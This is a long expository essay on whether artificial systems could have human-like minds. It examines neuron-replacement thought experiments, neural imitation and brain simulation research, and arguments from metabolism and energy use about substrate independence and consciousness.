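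Abilities that are separately realisable may not be realisable together, as in the imaginary case where there were three mechanisms for memory and three for vision, but only one combination worked. A machine that sees and another that converses don't show whether one machine could have the full range of human abilities and feelings, connected as they are in us. As single systems steadily gain new abilities, it becomes less likely that the abilities themselves conflict, but we learn little from this about feelings or growing up.

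Crows and octopuses don't settle the matter either, because they share only some of our abilities and live very differently from us. As far as anyone knows, a human-like mind has evolved in only one lineage, so there is no second case to compare. Artificial systems that write and talk like people are not an independent case, because they learned to do so from people. A simulation of a whole human brain would also not be independent, because it would be a copy, but it would test more directly whether the same organisation in another material is enough for such a mind. A more modest test would be to find what could replace a single neuron in an otherwise unchanged brain.

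## What an artificial replacement for a neuron would have to do

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input just as the neuron would have. The neighbouring cells receive the signals they would have received anyway, so the person goes on talking and acting as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. If the person's mind survives, it doesn't depend on living tissue.

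Zenon Pylyshyn described an artificial replacement for neurons in 1980, in a reply to John Searle, who held that brains have causal powers a computer would lack even if it ran the right program. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) quotes Pylyshyn's prediction that "you would in all likelihood just keep right on speaking" as before. Pylyshyn objected that, on Searle's view, you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words. Tom Cuda discussed similar cases in *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985), an attack on the view that only neurons can support a mind. David Chalmers later based two arguments about conscious experience on the same scenario.

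### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a principle of organisational invariance, according to which two systems with the same functional organisation, described finely enough, have the same experiences. A functional organisation is a set of parts whose states depend on one another and on inputs, as in his combinatorial-state automata. The description is fine enough if it fixes everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. He calls two systems that share such an organisation functional isomorphs.

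The fading qualia argument starts by assuming that the principle is false:

1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience altogether because it is made of silicon. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot.
2. Between the person and Robot there is a series of systems, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last. They all have the same functional organisation.
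3. The person has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many steps.
4. If it vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron would switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has such a jump, and any particular place for it would be arbitrary.
5. If it faded, some system in the middle would have dim experiences and be wrong about all of them.
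6. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot probably has experiences like the person's.

Chalmers calls the system in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe sees the players' bright red uniforms as a faint pink, but he works the same way as the original person, so he judges and says that they are bright red. He complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge.

People can be wrong about their experiences, and some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have an impairment that affects how they form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade at the same time.

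Searle accepted that experience might fade. He imagined a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind, but who hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts, and Searle would hardly attribute the patient's despair to the chips. Searle also considered that the patient might slowly become paralysed. Chalmers set this case aside because the chips would then have failed to do what the neurons did.

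In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen looks for a way to deny that anyone like Joe exists. He assumes that it can be vague whether a system is conscious, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald, and that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. The systems partway through the replacement might then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, so none of them would have a dim experience to be wrong about. He considers the assumption about holistic structure the weakest part of his reply.

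### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers directs his second argument against this possibility too. If he replaces the brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must noticeably change the experience, because ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue.

Chalmers then imagines installing the chips for that step in the person's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the chips or the original neurons to the rest of the brain. Each flip of the switch would change how an apple looks, from red to blue or back. But the functional organisation is the same in both positions, so the person would not remark on the change or even pause. He finds it extremely implausible that someone could pay full attention to such a change without noticing it.

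He admits that the argument has gaps. It doesn't rule out differences in experience that are too slight to notice. It also doesn't rule out that a large difference in speed would change experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't simply be switched in. He also points out that the molecules in a living neuron are always changing, so anyone who thinks that qualia depend on such details has to accept that their own qualia may be changing now without their noticing.

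Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* that Ned Block considers replacement arguments question-begging. Even if replacing the hardware left behaviour unchanged, it wouldn't follow that experience stayed the same, since that is what the two sides disagree about. Chalmers doesn't claim to have a proof. He says the arguments show how much someone has to accept to deny the principle, and that they concern what is possible under the actual laws of nature.

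A premise of both arguments is that a chip can match a neuron's function. Chalmers defends it only briefly. Prosthetic arms and legs exist, and he sees no reason why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle. If silicon chips turned out to be too bulky, gradual replacement would still be possible between some other systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those systems. How plausible the premise is depends on what a neuron's function includes.

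### Cao's catalogue

In the simplest picture, a neuron receives signals at its synapses and sends out all-or-nothing pulses called spikes. Rosa Cao, who proposed the contravariance principle with Yamins, argues that this picture leaves out much of what neuroscientists have discovered since the 1980s.

A neuron's ion channels control whether a spike travels along it. The relevant unit is sometimes only part of the cell, because some dendrites (the branches that receive signals) produce local spikes and release transmitter with little or no effect on the cell body. A chip would therefore have to reproduce what happens within the branches as well as what leaves the cell. It would also have to work at the right speed, because many mental processes have to keep pace with one another and with outside events, such as the flight of a ball that a person is trying to catch.

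Some signals don't travel along the brain's wiring. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes and can affect nearby cells whether or not a synapse connects them to its source. A chip replacing a cell that uses nitric oxide would have to release and detect the gas in the right places. Neurons and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also release ATP, the cell's energy carrier, as a signal. Block adds that some neurons are joined by channels called gap junctions, through which many kinds of molecule pass directly.

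Glia called astrocytes help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Blood vessels also influence neurons, partly through nitric oxide, and neurons release dopamine, which affects blood flow. A chip that used no oxygen might therefore change the blood supply to the living cells around it.

Neurons also change as they work. Cao counts these internal changes among a neuron's outputs because they affect how it will respond in future. If a neuron responds more strongly to an input it has received many times, its replacement must do so too. A fixed table of inputs and outputs would therefore not be enough, even if it were accurate when the neuron was replaced.

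The catalogue shows that a full replacement must do more than reproduce spikes, but it doesn't show that a full replacement is impossible. Chalmers already allowed that if glia matter, they belong to the functional organisation and the surgeon must replace them too. A functionalist can treat blood vessels and nitric oxide the same way. Much of the chemistry is needed only where chips meet living cells. In Chalmers's version, neighbouring chips exchange digital signals, so chips surrounded by other chips wouldn't need real nitric oxide, only some way to pass on the same information.

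Cao has a stronger argument about the amount of computation needed. Simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount. If a chip had to do this for every protein in a neuron, it might be physically impossible to build one that is fast and small enough. But a chip may not need to track each protein if a simpler calculation can predict their combined effect.

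### Godfrey-Smith on divergence

Peter Godfrey-Smith's main objection is that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material doesn't make sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, for example, and there is no correct answer to how late it can be and still count as doing the same thing. He credits Cao with changing his mind about the biological details, but this objection doesn't depend on any particular detail she lists.

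As the surgeon replaced more neurons, these small differences would accumulate. The brain's internal processes would change, and so would the person's behaviour, at first only in details such as the timing of a movement or how exactly the person could repeat it. Experience might then change too, "first a little, then a lot". The person with the switch might not notice anything, but someone measuring from outside could detect the difference.

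If Godfrey-Smith is right, step 2 of the fading qualia argument is false, because the systems in the series don't have exactly the same organisation. A functionalist can respond by weakening the step. Suppose the timing of Joe's spikes is slightly off, and only laboratory instruments can detect how his behaviour differs from the original person's. If his experience of red has faded almost to nothing, the loss is far greater than any change in how he works, and he is still wrong about what he sees.

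A critic can avoid this result only by saying that the functional differences also become large. But then, much as in Searle's case of paralysis, Joe's brain no longer works like the original, so his loss of experience is no counterexample to Chalmers's principle. The dispute therefore depends partly on how closely devices can imitate neurons and whether the remaining errors stay small.

### Imitating one cortical neuron

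How complicated an imitation has to be depends on what it must reproduce. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a finding by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel (2003) that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, takes an artificial network with at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Work of that period aimed to reproduce the neuron's average firing rate.

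In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) took on the harder task of predicting each spike to the millisecond. They used a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with a full tree of dendrites and 12 types of ion channel. They fed the model cell random input, recorded its output, and trained artificial networks of various sizes to produce the same output from the same input.

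A network with seven layers of 128 units fitted the model cell well. Given a millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network rated a spike as more likely in the first about 99 per cent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

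Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage around them and hence on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate it. A human neuron may be harder to imitate than a rat neuron. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the dendrites of a modelled human cell can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell of the same type.

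The score of 99 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron is silent most of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues' network scored even higher in a preliminary test on a much simpler model neuron, which fired about twice a second. At the setting they chose, the network still falsely predicted spikes in 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds, or about two every second. Some of these were probably real spikes predicted slightly too early or too late, but a brain would receive them as extra signals.

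The depth of the network is also only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity because, as the researchers pointed out, a smaller network might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a different design, in which each unit keeps several slowly fading memories of its recent input. This design imitated the same kind of model cell with a few thousand adjustable numbers, where the earlier networks had needed millions.

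These networks reproduce how a cell turns electrical input into spikes, and they run several orders of magnitude faster than the model they imitate. This weakens Cao's argument about the resources required, by showing that one can predict a neuron's spikes well without following all the processes that produce them. But the networks were matched to a model of a neuron, not a living one, and the model left out glia, blood vessels and nitric oxide. Its synapses also had fixed strengths, so the networks did not have to reproduce learning.

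### Electronic neurons among living ones

A program that predicts a neuron's spikes can't replace the neuron unless something also delivers those spikes to the neighbouring cells. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) therefore distinguishes simulations from duplicates. A simulation shares a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate must also have the same relevant measurable properties and work by the same relevant causal processes. Brinz counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate even though it isn't the same natural kind as a biological heart. A computer model of a heart is a simulation and can't keep a patient alive.

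Electronic circuits can already duplicate some electrical properties of neurons. Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a silicon neuron in 1991 that responded to an injected current with a pattern of spikes like that of a cortical neuron. Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues (2019) fitted their circuits to recordings from living neurons in the hippocampus and in the network that controls breathing. Their solid-state neurons responded almost identically to the living cells over a wide range of injected currents. But an injected current is a much simpler input than the signals a neuron receives through thousands of synapses spread over its dendrites.

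Attila Szücs and colleagues (2000) came closer to the philosophers' story with the lobster's version of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm. They connected an electronic neuron to living neurons from this circuit so that current could flow both ways. The living neurons had lost their normal rhythm when they were isolated from the rest of the network. When the electronic neuron fired in time with them, the rhythm returned. The electronic neuron therefore restored the function of a living circuit, but only a simple rhythm, and through an electrical connection that the experimenters could adjust. The device did not reproduce the chemistry of the missing cells.

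*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes an experiment on chemical signalling by Scott Keene and colleagues (2020). They placed cells that release the neurotransmitter dopamine on a device made of a conducting polymer. The dopamine reacted at one of the device's electrodes and left a lasting change in how well the device conducted, roughly as activity at a synapse changes its strength. But the device imitated only the receiving side of one synapse and did not send signals on to another neuron.

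Successfully replacing one neuron in a large brain would be weak evidence, because brains can tolerate the loss of many cells. The person might behave normally with a chip that did nothing. A better test would replace enough of a circuit that the person would lose an ability if the chips didn't work.

### A prosthesis for memory

Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested a memory prosthesis that imitates part of the hippocampus. Signals in the hippocampus pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers recorded both regions in patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. They built a mathematical model of how activity in CA3 led to activity in CA1 when patients remembered an image correctly. Then, while patients tried to memorise new images, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model produced.

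In a study of eight patients, short-term memory for images improved by 37 per cent over baseline. In a second task, recognition of photographs seen up to 75 minutes earlier improved by 35 per cent. These effects are large, but the study was small and the patients' epilepsy may have affected their memory.

The device reproduced part of the relation between the firing times of two groups of neurons, but it did not replace either group. The patients' own CA3 and CA1 cells remained in place, and the rest of the brain did everything else involved in seeing, storing and recognising the images. Theodore Berger and colleagues (2011) had come nearer to replacement in rats. They impaired the hippocampus with a drug and used the same type of stimulation to restore performance on a memory task, though the stimulation still had to work through living cells.

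The living brain also adapts to what an implant provides. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 of the hair cells that send most sound signals to the brain. A cochlear implant bypasses them with roughly 12 to 24 electrodes, yet many people learn to understand speech with it over the following months. A very crude replacement can therefore restore an important ability, but this is partly because neurons learn to interpret the new signals. A surgeon who replaced the whole brain would leave no neurons to make up for the chips' mistakes.

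### Simulating whole brains

Simulations avoid the problem of connecting chips to tissue, and they can include every neuron in a small brain. Philip Shiu, Gabriella Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. They took the wiring from electron microscope images and used a predicted transmitter for each neuron. Otherwise, the simulated neurons all had the same simple electrical properties. Each added up its inputs, gradually lost charge, and fired when it reached a threshold.

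When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its mouthparts and feed. It also predicted parts of the circuit for cleaning the antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check matched experiments on flies.

The model left out almost everything in Cao's catalogue, including the variety of ion channels, diffusing chemicals, glia and learning. For these reflexes, the wiring and the sign of each connection evidently determine a great deal. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because they depend on fewer of the brain's properties. Her doubts are about reproducing everything a brain does in ordinary life. The simulated fly doesn't get hungry or learn which smells to avoid, so it doesn't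 resolve those doubts.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's pathways for detecting motion. They knew the wiring but not the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they adjusted these properties until the network could detect movement. The model agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies. Knowing the wiring and the task was thus enough to predict much of how the real cells respond, without a detailed record of their chemistry.

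The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known their wiring since the 1980s. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not spread as models based on the wiring predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the discrepancy came from chemical signals that neurons send outside their synapses, which the wiring diagram doesn't include.

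*Is the mind a program?* sets out two conditions for a practical brain simulation. It must ignore most of the brain's physical detail, or it would be too complex to run. The details it keeps must also be enough to predict how those same details will change, without information about the ones it ignores. The worm's wiring and firing don't meet the second condition, because they are not enough to predict how activity spreads through its head. Adding the missing chemical signals might be enough, and the simulation would still be far simpler than one that included every molecule.

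Larger simulations have to compute much more activity, so speed becomes a problem. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer that fills a large hall. The simulation had about nine million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and each simulated second took about half a minute to compute. The neurons did not learn, and the cortex was not connected to a body. Such a simulation is too slow to replace living tissue, which has to respond in real time. Replacing the detailed neurons with simple networks could make simulations faster, and Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) trained networks for that purpose in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*.

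### Noise and the growth of errors

Chalmers has an answer to Godfrey-Smith that doesn't require perfect chips. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argued that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating our cognitive capacities. Because of random processes inside a neuron, the same input can produce a range of outputs. A chip whose output falls within that range does as well as the neuron can reliably do, even if the neuron would have responded differently on that occasion.

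Michael London and colleagues (2010) estimated that when a neuron in a rat's cortex fires one extra spike, it causes about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to. If those spikes had similar effects, two copies of a brain that differed by a single spike would soon differ in the exact timing of spikes throughout the cortex. The researchers concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire and much less on exactly when.

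We should therefore compare a brain with chips to the original brain by the range of things that each might do. It would be unreasonable to require the brain with chips to do exactly what the original would have done, because even the original, started twice from almost the same state, would not do exactly the same thing both times.

But errors within a neuron's normal range may not cancel out as random noise does. Suppose 10,000 chips have independent timing errors of about a millisecond, some early and some late. Most of the errors cancel, so the average error is about a hundredth of a millisecond. If every chip is instead a millisecond late, the average error is a full millisecond. The chips could easily share such a fault if they came from the same factory.

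Learning can also turn a small error into a large one. Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo (1998) found that a connection between two hippocampal neurons strengthened if the sending cell repeatedly fired just before the receiving cell, and weakened if it fired just after. If a neuron normally fires one millisecond before its target, a replacement that is two milliseconds late will fire one millisecond after it. The connection may then weaken when it should have strengthened, which would affect the next day's activity.

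Whether such errors remain small depends on what the brain does with them. Let d be the difference between a connection's actual strength and the strength it would otherwise have had. Suppose that each day the brain multiplies the existing difference by a factor k, and the chip adds a new error e:

d(tomorrow) = k × d(today) + e

If k is 0.9, the brain corrects a tenth of the difference each day, and d never exceeds 10e. If k is 1, nothing corrects the difference, and d reaches 50e after 50 days. If k is 1.1, learning amplifies the difference, and d passes 1,100e in the same time. If k is greater than 1, a better chip, with a smaller e, only delays the problem. Real learning involves billions of connections that affect one another, so no single k describes a brain, but learning can still either correct errors or amplify them.

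Living neurons correct some errors. Gina Turrigiano and colleagues (1998) found that when they kept cortical neurons unusually active or inactive for a long time, the cells adjusted the strengths of their synapses, which brought their firing back towards normal. Neurons need such mechanisms because they keep replacing their proteins and other molecules over lives that can last many years. Medical Xpress (2014) explains this turnover in a report on a model from Marder's laboratory of how cells regulate themselves while it happens. The brain therefore constantly survives one kind of gradual replacement, though the new parts are of the same kind as the old.

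Even in a biological brain, an ability can outlast large changes in what individual cells do. For about a month, Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons in mice running through a virtual maze. The animals' performance remained stable, but the neurons active at each point in the maze changed greatly over the weeks.

Godfrey-Smith replies that a neuron's activity continually changes the rules it works by, so the effects of noise and learning compound over time. Comparing a neuron and a chip on a single operation misses this difference, which he considers the most important. He regards it as a further functional difference between living and artificial systems.

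He is right that a chip could pass a test lasting a few seconds and still go wrong over years. But divergence alone doesn't distinguish chips from neurons, because two copies of the same living brain would also diverge. It would count against the chips if the brain began to do things that healthy brains don't, such as losing the ability to learn or having seizures. None of the devices described above has replaced a neuron in a learning brain for long enough to find out whether this would happen. Living cells also correct the brain's errors, so the more of them the surgeon replaces, the more correcting the chips would have to do.

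### If neurons can't be replaced

If no chip could match a neuron closely enough for gradual replacement to work, Chalmers's arguments would not support the claim that a silicon brain could be conscious. This would not refute his principle, which is only that any system with the same organisation has the same experiences. Mogensen points out that the principle could be true even if no system without neurons and glia could be conscious, because the laws of nature may not allow other materials to have the required organisation. Cao takes no position on whether organisation determines experience. She asks whether anything except a brain could have the brain's organisation.

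Failure to replace neurons with chips would not show that artificial minds are impossible. Replacing a neuron in a working brain is in some ways harder than building a mind from scratch, because the chip has to fit into a tiny space and exchange chemicals with living cells. Nobody could turn a running clockwork watch into a quartz watch by replacing one gear at a time, but quartz watches still tell the time. An artificial mind could be organised differently from a brain, with parts designed to work with each other rather than with neurons. Chalmers's arguments would not apply to such a mind, so people would need other grounds for thinking that it had experiences.

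Godfrey-Smith doesn't rule out artificial consciousness either. He thinks it would need hardware more like a brain than present computers are, with large-scale patterns of electrical activity as well as connections between individual units. He adds that such a system might not have to be alive, and "may well be something we could build".

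## Metabolism, energy and the case for living matter

Godfrey-Smith suggests only cautiously that a conscious machine might not have to be alive, because he has also argued that being alive is part of how human minds work. Every known mind belongs to an organism with a metabolism, the chemical reactions by which it obtains energy, builds and repairs its parts, and gets rid of waste. Metabolism might only supply energy, in which case an artificial mind could use a battery. It might also carry out some mental functions itself. Or it might be necessary for consciousness in its own right, so that a device without it would have no experiences however well it did everything else.

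### Fuel and signal in one molecule

Cells use ATP as fuel. Splitting off one of its three phosphate groups releases energy that the cell's proteins can use. A neuron uses much of its ATP to run pumps in its membrane. Each spike lets sodium into the cell and potassium out, and the pumps reverse this by moving three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for every molecule of ATP. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) estimated that one spike in a rodent's cortex lets in more than a billion sodium ions, so pumping them out takes nearly 400 million molecules of ATP. Later estimates are lower but still large.

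ATP also acts as a signal outside the cell. The fluid between cells contains very little of it, perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the concentration inside, so even a small release raises the level sharply. Some ATP receptors are channels that open when ATP binds, which makes a neuron more likely to fire. A damaged cell leaks ATP, and the brain's immune cells extend their branches towards the leak. Enzymes soon strip the phosphates from the released ATP and leave adenosine, which makes many neurons less active. Coffee keeps people awake mainly because caffeine blocks adenosine receptors.

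The amount of ATP left in a neuron can also affect how it fires. Some neurons have potassium channels that ATP holds shut. When ATP runs low, the channels open, potassium flows out, and the cell becomes harder to excite, which saves energy.

Engineers normally use separate parts to supply power, carry messages and monitor energy. A phone has a battery, a radio, and a gauge that measures charge so that the software can save power. The phone still slows down when its battery runs low, so a machine can copy the relation between fuel and activity without using its fuel as a signal. Copying everything else that depends on ATP as well would be harder. When a neuron runs short of ATP, its firing, its repairs and the signals it sends all change, and the size of each change depends on the others. These facts show that upkeep affects signalling in brains, but not how much of this interdependence a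 mind requires.

### Living activity as part of the function

An argument that a mind requires a good deal of it comes from Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). In outline:

1. Every system has coarser and finer functions, and the finer ones matter to what its experiences are like.
2. The finer functions of a human brain include living activity: processing within each cell, exchanges of signals between cells, self-maintenance and the control of boundaries.
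3. Computers of the usual kind process information but have no metabolism, so they can share only coarse functions with a brain, such as perceiving, learning and deciding.
4. Therefore, what a computer has in common with us is no reason to think that its experiences could be like ours.

This conclusion is narrower than it may look. He accepts that a computer can really learn and perceive, in a coarse sense, and he doesn't claim to show that it has no experience at all. He also remains a functionalist. He objects to silicon because he thinks it will not do the same things as a brain. If it did, he wouldn't count its chemistry against it. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, he took the same position in a 2026 article for IAI News, where he denied that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in whether they are conscious.

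Much of Godfrey-Smith's case concerns the conditions in which cells work. Metabolism takes place at a scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and in water, whose molecules strike any larger molecule trillions of times a second. These collisions exert much stronger forces than any of the cell's working parts can. A cell works by biasing the random movement so that, on average, it goes in a useful direction. The biophysicist Peter Hoffmann, on whom Godfrey-Smith draws, argues that such parts can run entirely by themselves only at this scale and in this setting.

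If Hoffmann is right, life could hardly have begun among dry objects the size of gears. Like Shapiro's historical constraints, this limits what could have arisen without help, but a mind that people build doesn't have to arise that way. Godfrey-Smith allows that artefacts might have a different relation to energy once there are living things to make them.

He connects metabolism with the mind through very simple organisms. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the level of a chemical now with the level a few seconds ago. If conditions are improving, it swims straight, and if they are getting worse, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A digital camera also senses and computes, but the bacterium does so in a way that keeps it alive, and he thinks this gives it a minimal point of view. He thinks experience also requires richer sensing and action, such as animals have.

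A functionalist is most likely to reject premise 1 and say that the finer functions are merely the brain's way of carrying out the coarser ones. Godfrey-Smith answers that some of the finer functions matter to cognition independently of that role. His main example is again that living neurons change through use, and the brain can use these changes to learn. Engineers design computers not to change in this way unless programmed to.

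The example shows that a fine detail can matter, but not that only metabolism can provide it. A program can make a computer change with use, and engineers have built memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Self-maintenance is a better case for him, since nothing can perform that function without maintaining itself. He then has to explain why self-maintenance should affect experience. He argues that it makes an organism a subject, with some states it seeks and others it avoids. Anyone who thinks a system could have goals of its own without a metabolism will want a further argument.

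### Machines at the scale of molecules

Tyler Brunet and Marta Halina replied to him in *Minds, Machines, and Molecules* (2020). They took his account to distinguish living activity by its scale, context and randomness, and argued that molecular machines already have these features. Chemists design these machines to work among the same random collisions as the parts of a cell.

In 2017, Anupama Thubagere, Lulu Qian and colleagues described one such machine, a short strand of DNA that wanders at random over a DNA surface on which two types of molecule are scattered. When it bumps into one of these molecules, it picks it up and carries it until it reaches the drop-off place for that type. In time it sorts them all. It needs no motor, because collisions with the surrounding molecules keep it moving.

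Brunet and Halina's argument shows that the physical setting Godfrey-Smith requires isn't exclusive to organisms. It doesn't follow that a strand of DNA feels anything, because he also requires self-maintenance and complex behaviour, and DNA doesn't feed or repair itself. Godfrey-Smith could accept that organisms aren't the only things with this setting, since he wrote that if people ever realise living activity artificially, they will do it by a different path from "familiar AI and robotics projects". Building machines out of molecules is such a path, though those built so far are very far from having a metabolism, let alone a brain.

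### The cost of thinking

The philosopher Paul Thagard bases his argument on the power that brains and computers use. His target is substrate independence, the view that thinking and computing don't depend on any particular kind of physical material. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, reasons as follows:

1. How a physical system processes information depends on its energy.
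2. Its energy in turn depends on what the system is made of.
3. So how it processes information depends on what it is made of.
4. Substrate independence is therefore false.

He uses "depends on" to mean that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because dependence may not carry over from one step to the next. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

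The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses around 20 per cent of its energy. Its 86 billion neurons run on roughly 20 watts. Thagard reports an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart (2020) that an artificial network of that size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time. That is about the output of a nuclear power plant, and 25 million times what the brain uses.

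Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some of the organisation of nervous systems, use far less power. Their units connect mainly to others nearby, so signals travel short distances, and they use little power until they have a spike to send. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts, so 86 billion artificial neurons would need 86,000 chips and about six kilowatts. But each artificial neuron has only 256 inputs, whereas a neuron in the brain may have 10,000 connections, and allowing for this raises the power to about 235 kilowatts. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to link the chips and most of what real neurons do. Even so, the result is about 2,000 times less than half a gigawatt, and both figures are for silicon. A device's energy use therefore depends greatly on its organisation as well as its material.

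The laws of nature do set a minimum energy for erasing information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. It is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, whatever the material. TrueNorth can perform 46 billion synaptic operations a second on its 70 milliwatts, or about 1.5 × 10^-12 joules per operation, which is half a billion times Landauer's minimum. One operation may erase several bits, but silicon is clearly still far from the physical limit.

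A defender of substrate independence can also say that energy affects how efficiently and quickly a process runs, not what kind of process it is. An old laptop uses more power than a new one to run the same program. Thagard replies that quantitative differences can become qualitative ones. Animals with slightly too little food starve, and those that recognise predators too slowly die out. Following Suzana Herculano-Houzel, he attributes the rapid growth of our ancestors' brains about 1.5 million years ago to cooking, which let them get more energy from their food. He thinks that larger brains eventually made language and art possible.

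In these examples, a lack of energy matters because it stops a system from doing something, such as reacting in time. The argument therefore excludes any material that could never do the job fast enough with the power available. Thagard mentions a neural network built out of toilet paper, which would be too slow, too fragile and too wasteful to be useful. But the argument doesn't exclude a device that works fast enough and has the power it needs, however much energy it uses. Needing half a gigawatt is a practical obstacle, but no law of nature rules it out, since a power plant can supply that much.

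He also argues that the brain mechanisms that may produce consciousness use a lot of energy, and therefore might depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use. But boiling water takes a lot of energy too, and both gas and electricity can do it. To support this step, he would have to identify something that energy from glucose does for consciousness and that energy from a battery couldn't do. He grants that neuroscience can't yet explain how brains generate consciousness, and that his argument doesn't rule out artificial intelligence. His evidence shows that metabolism powers the brain's functions in animals, and that this has limited how brains could evolve.

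### Self-maintenance and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives living matter a larger role than either philosopher. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article on which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries, defends a form of biological naturalism. This is the family of views on which consciousness depends on features of living systems that ordinary computers lack. In his version, only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His positive argument has four main steps:

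1. A conscious perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and the most basic guesses serve to keep the body alive.
2. The work of staying alive goes on at every level, because each cell, including each neuron, continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary.
3. One principle, the minimisation of free energy, describes both the brain's guesses and the cell's upkeep.
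4. Therefore, consciousness probably depends on living material, and not just on a pattern of activity that any suitable computer could run.

The first step draws on predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the errors. Suppose it predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the signals indicate 36. It could revise the prediction to get the temperature right, or it could make the body shiver until the signals match the prediction, which helps the body survive. Seth thinks emotions and moods are predictions that regulate the body in this second way, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

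The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called systems that produce themselves autopoietic. A cell is autopoietic because it produces its own parts, unlike a car factory, which produces cars. Seth adds that a neuron's upkeep can determine when it fires. He cites Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023), who proposed that some spikes protect the cell by using up ATP. A neuron with plenty of unused ATP tends to build up harmful forms of oxygen.

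Free energy in the third step is a measure from probability theory. If an organism's model of the world gives a sensory signal s the probability p(s), then the surprisal of that signal is −ln p(s). A signal with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of about 0.7, and a signal with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. Organisms that stay alive spend most of their time in states that are normal for them, so their average surprisal is low. An organism can't measure surprisal directly, but it can in principle measure the free energy F, which is never smaller:

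F = −ln p(s) + D

Here D is the gap between the organism's current guess about the causes of the signal and the best guess its model allows, and it is never negative. The organism can reduce D by improving its guess, and it can reduce the surprisal by acting to bring about the signals it expects. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction errors.

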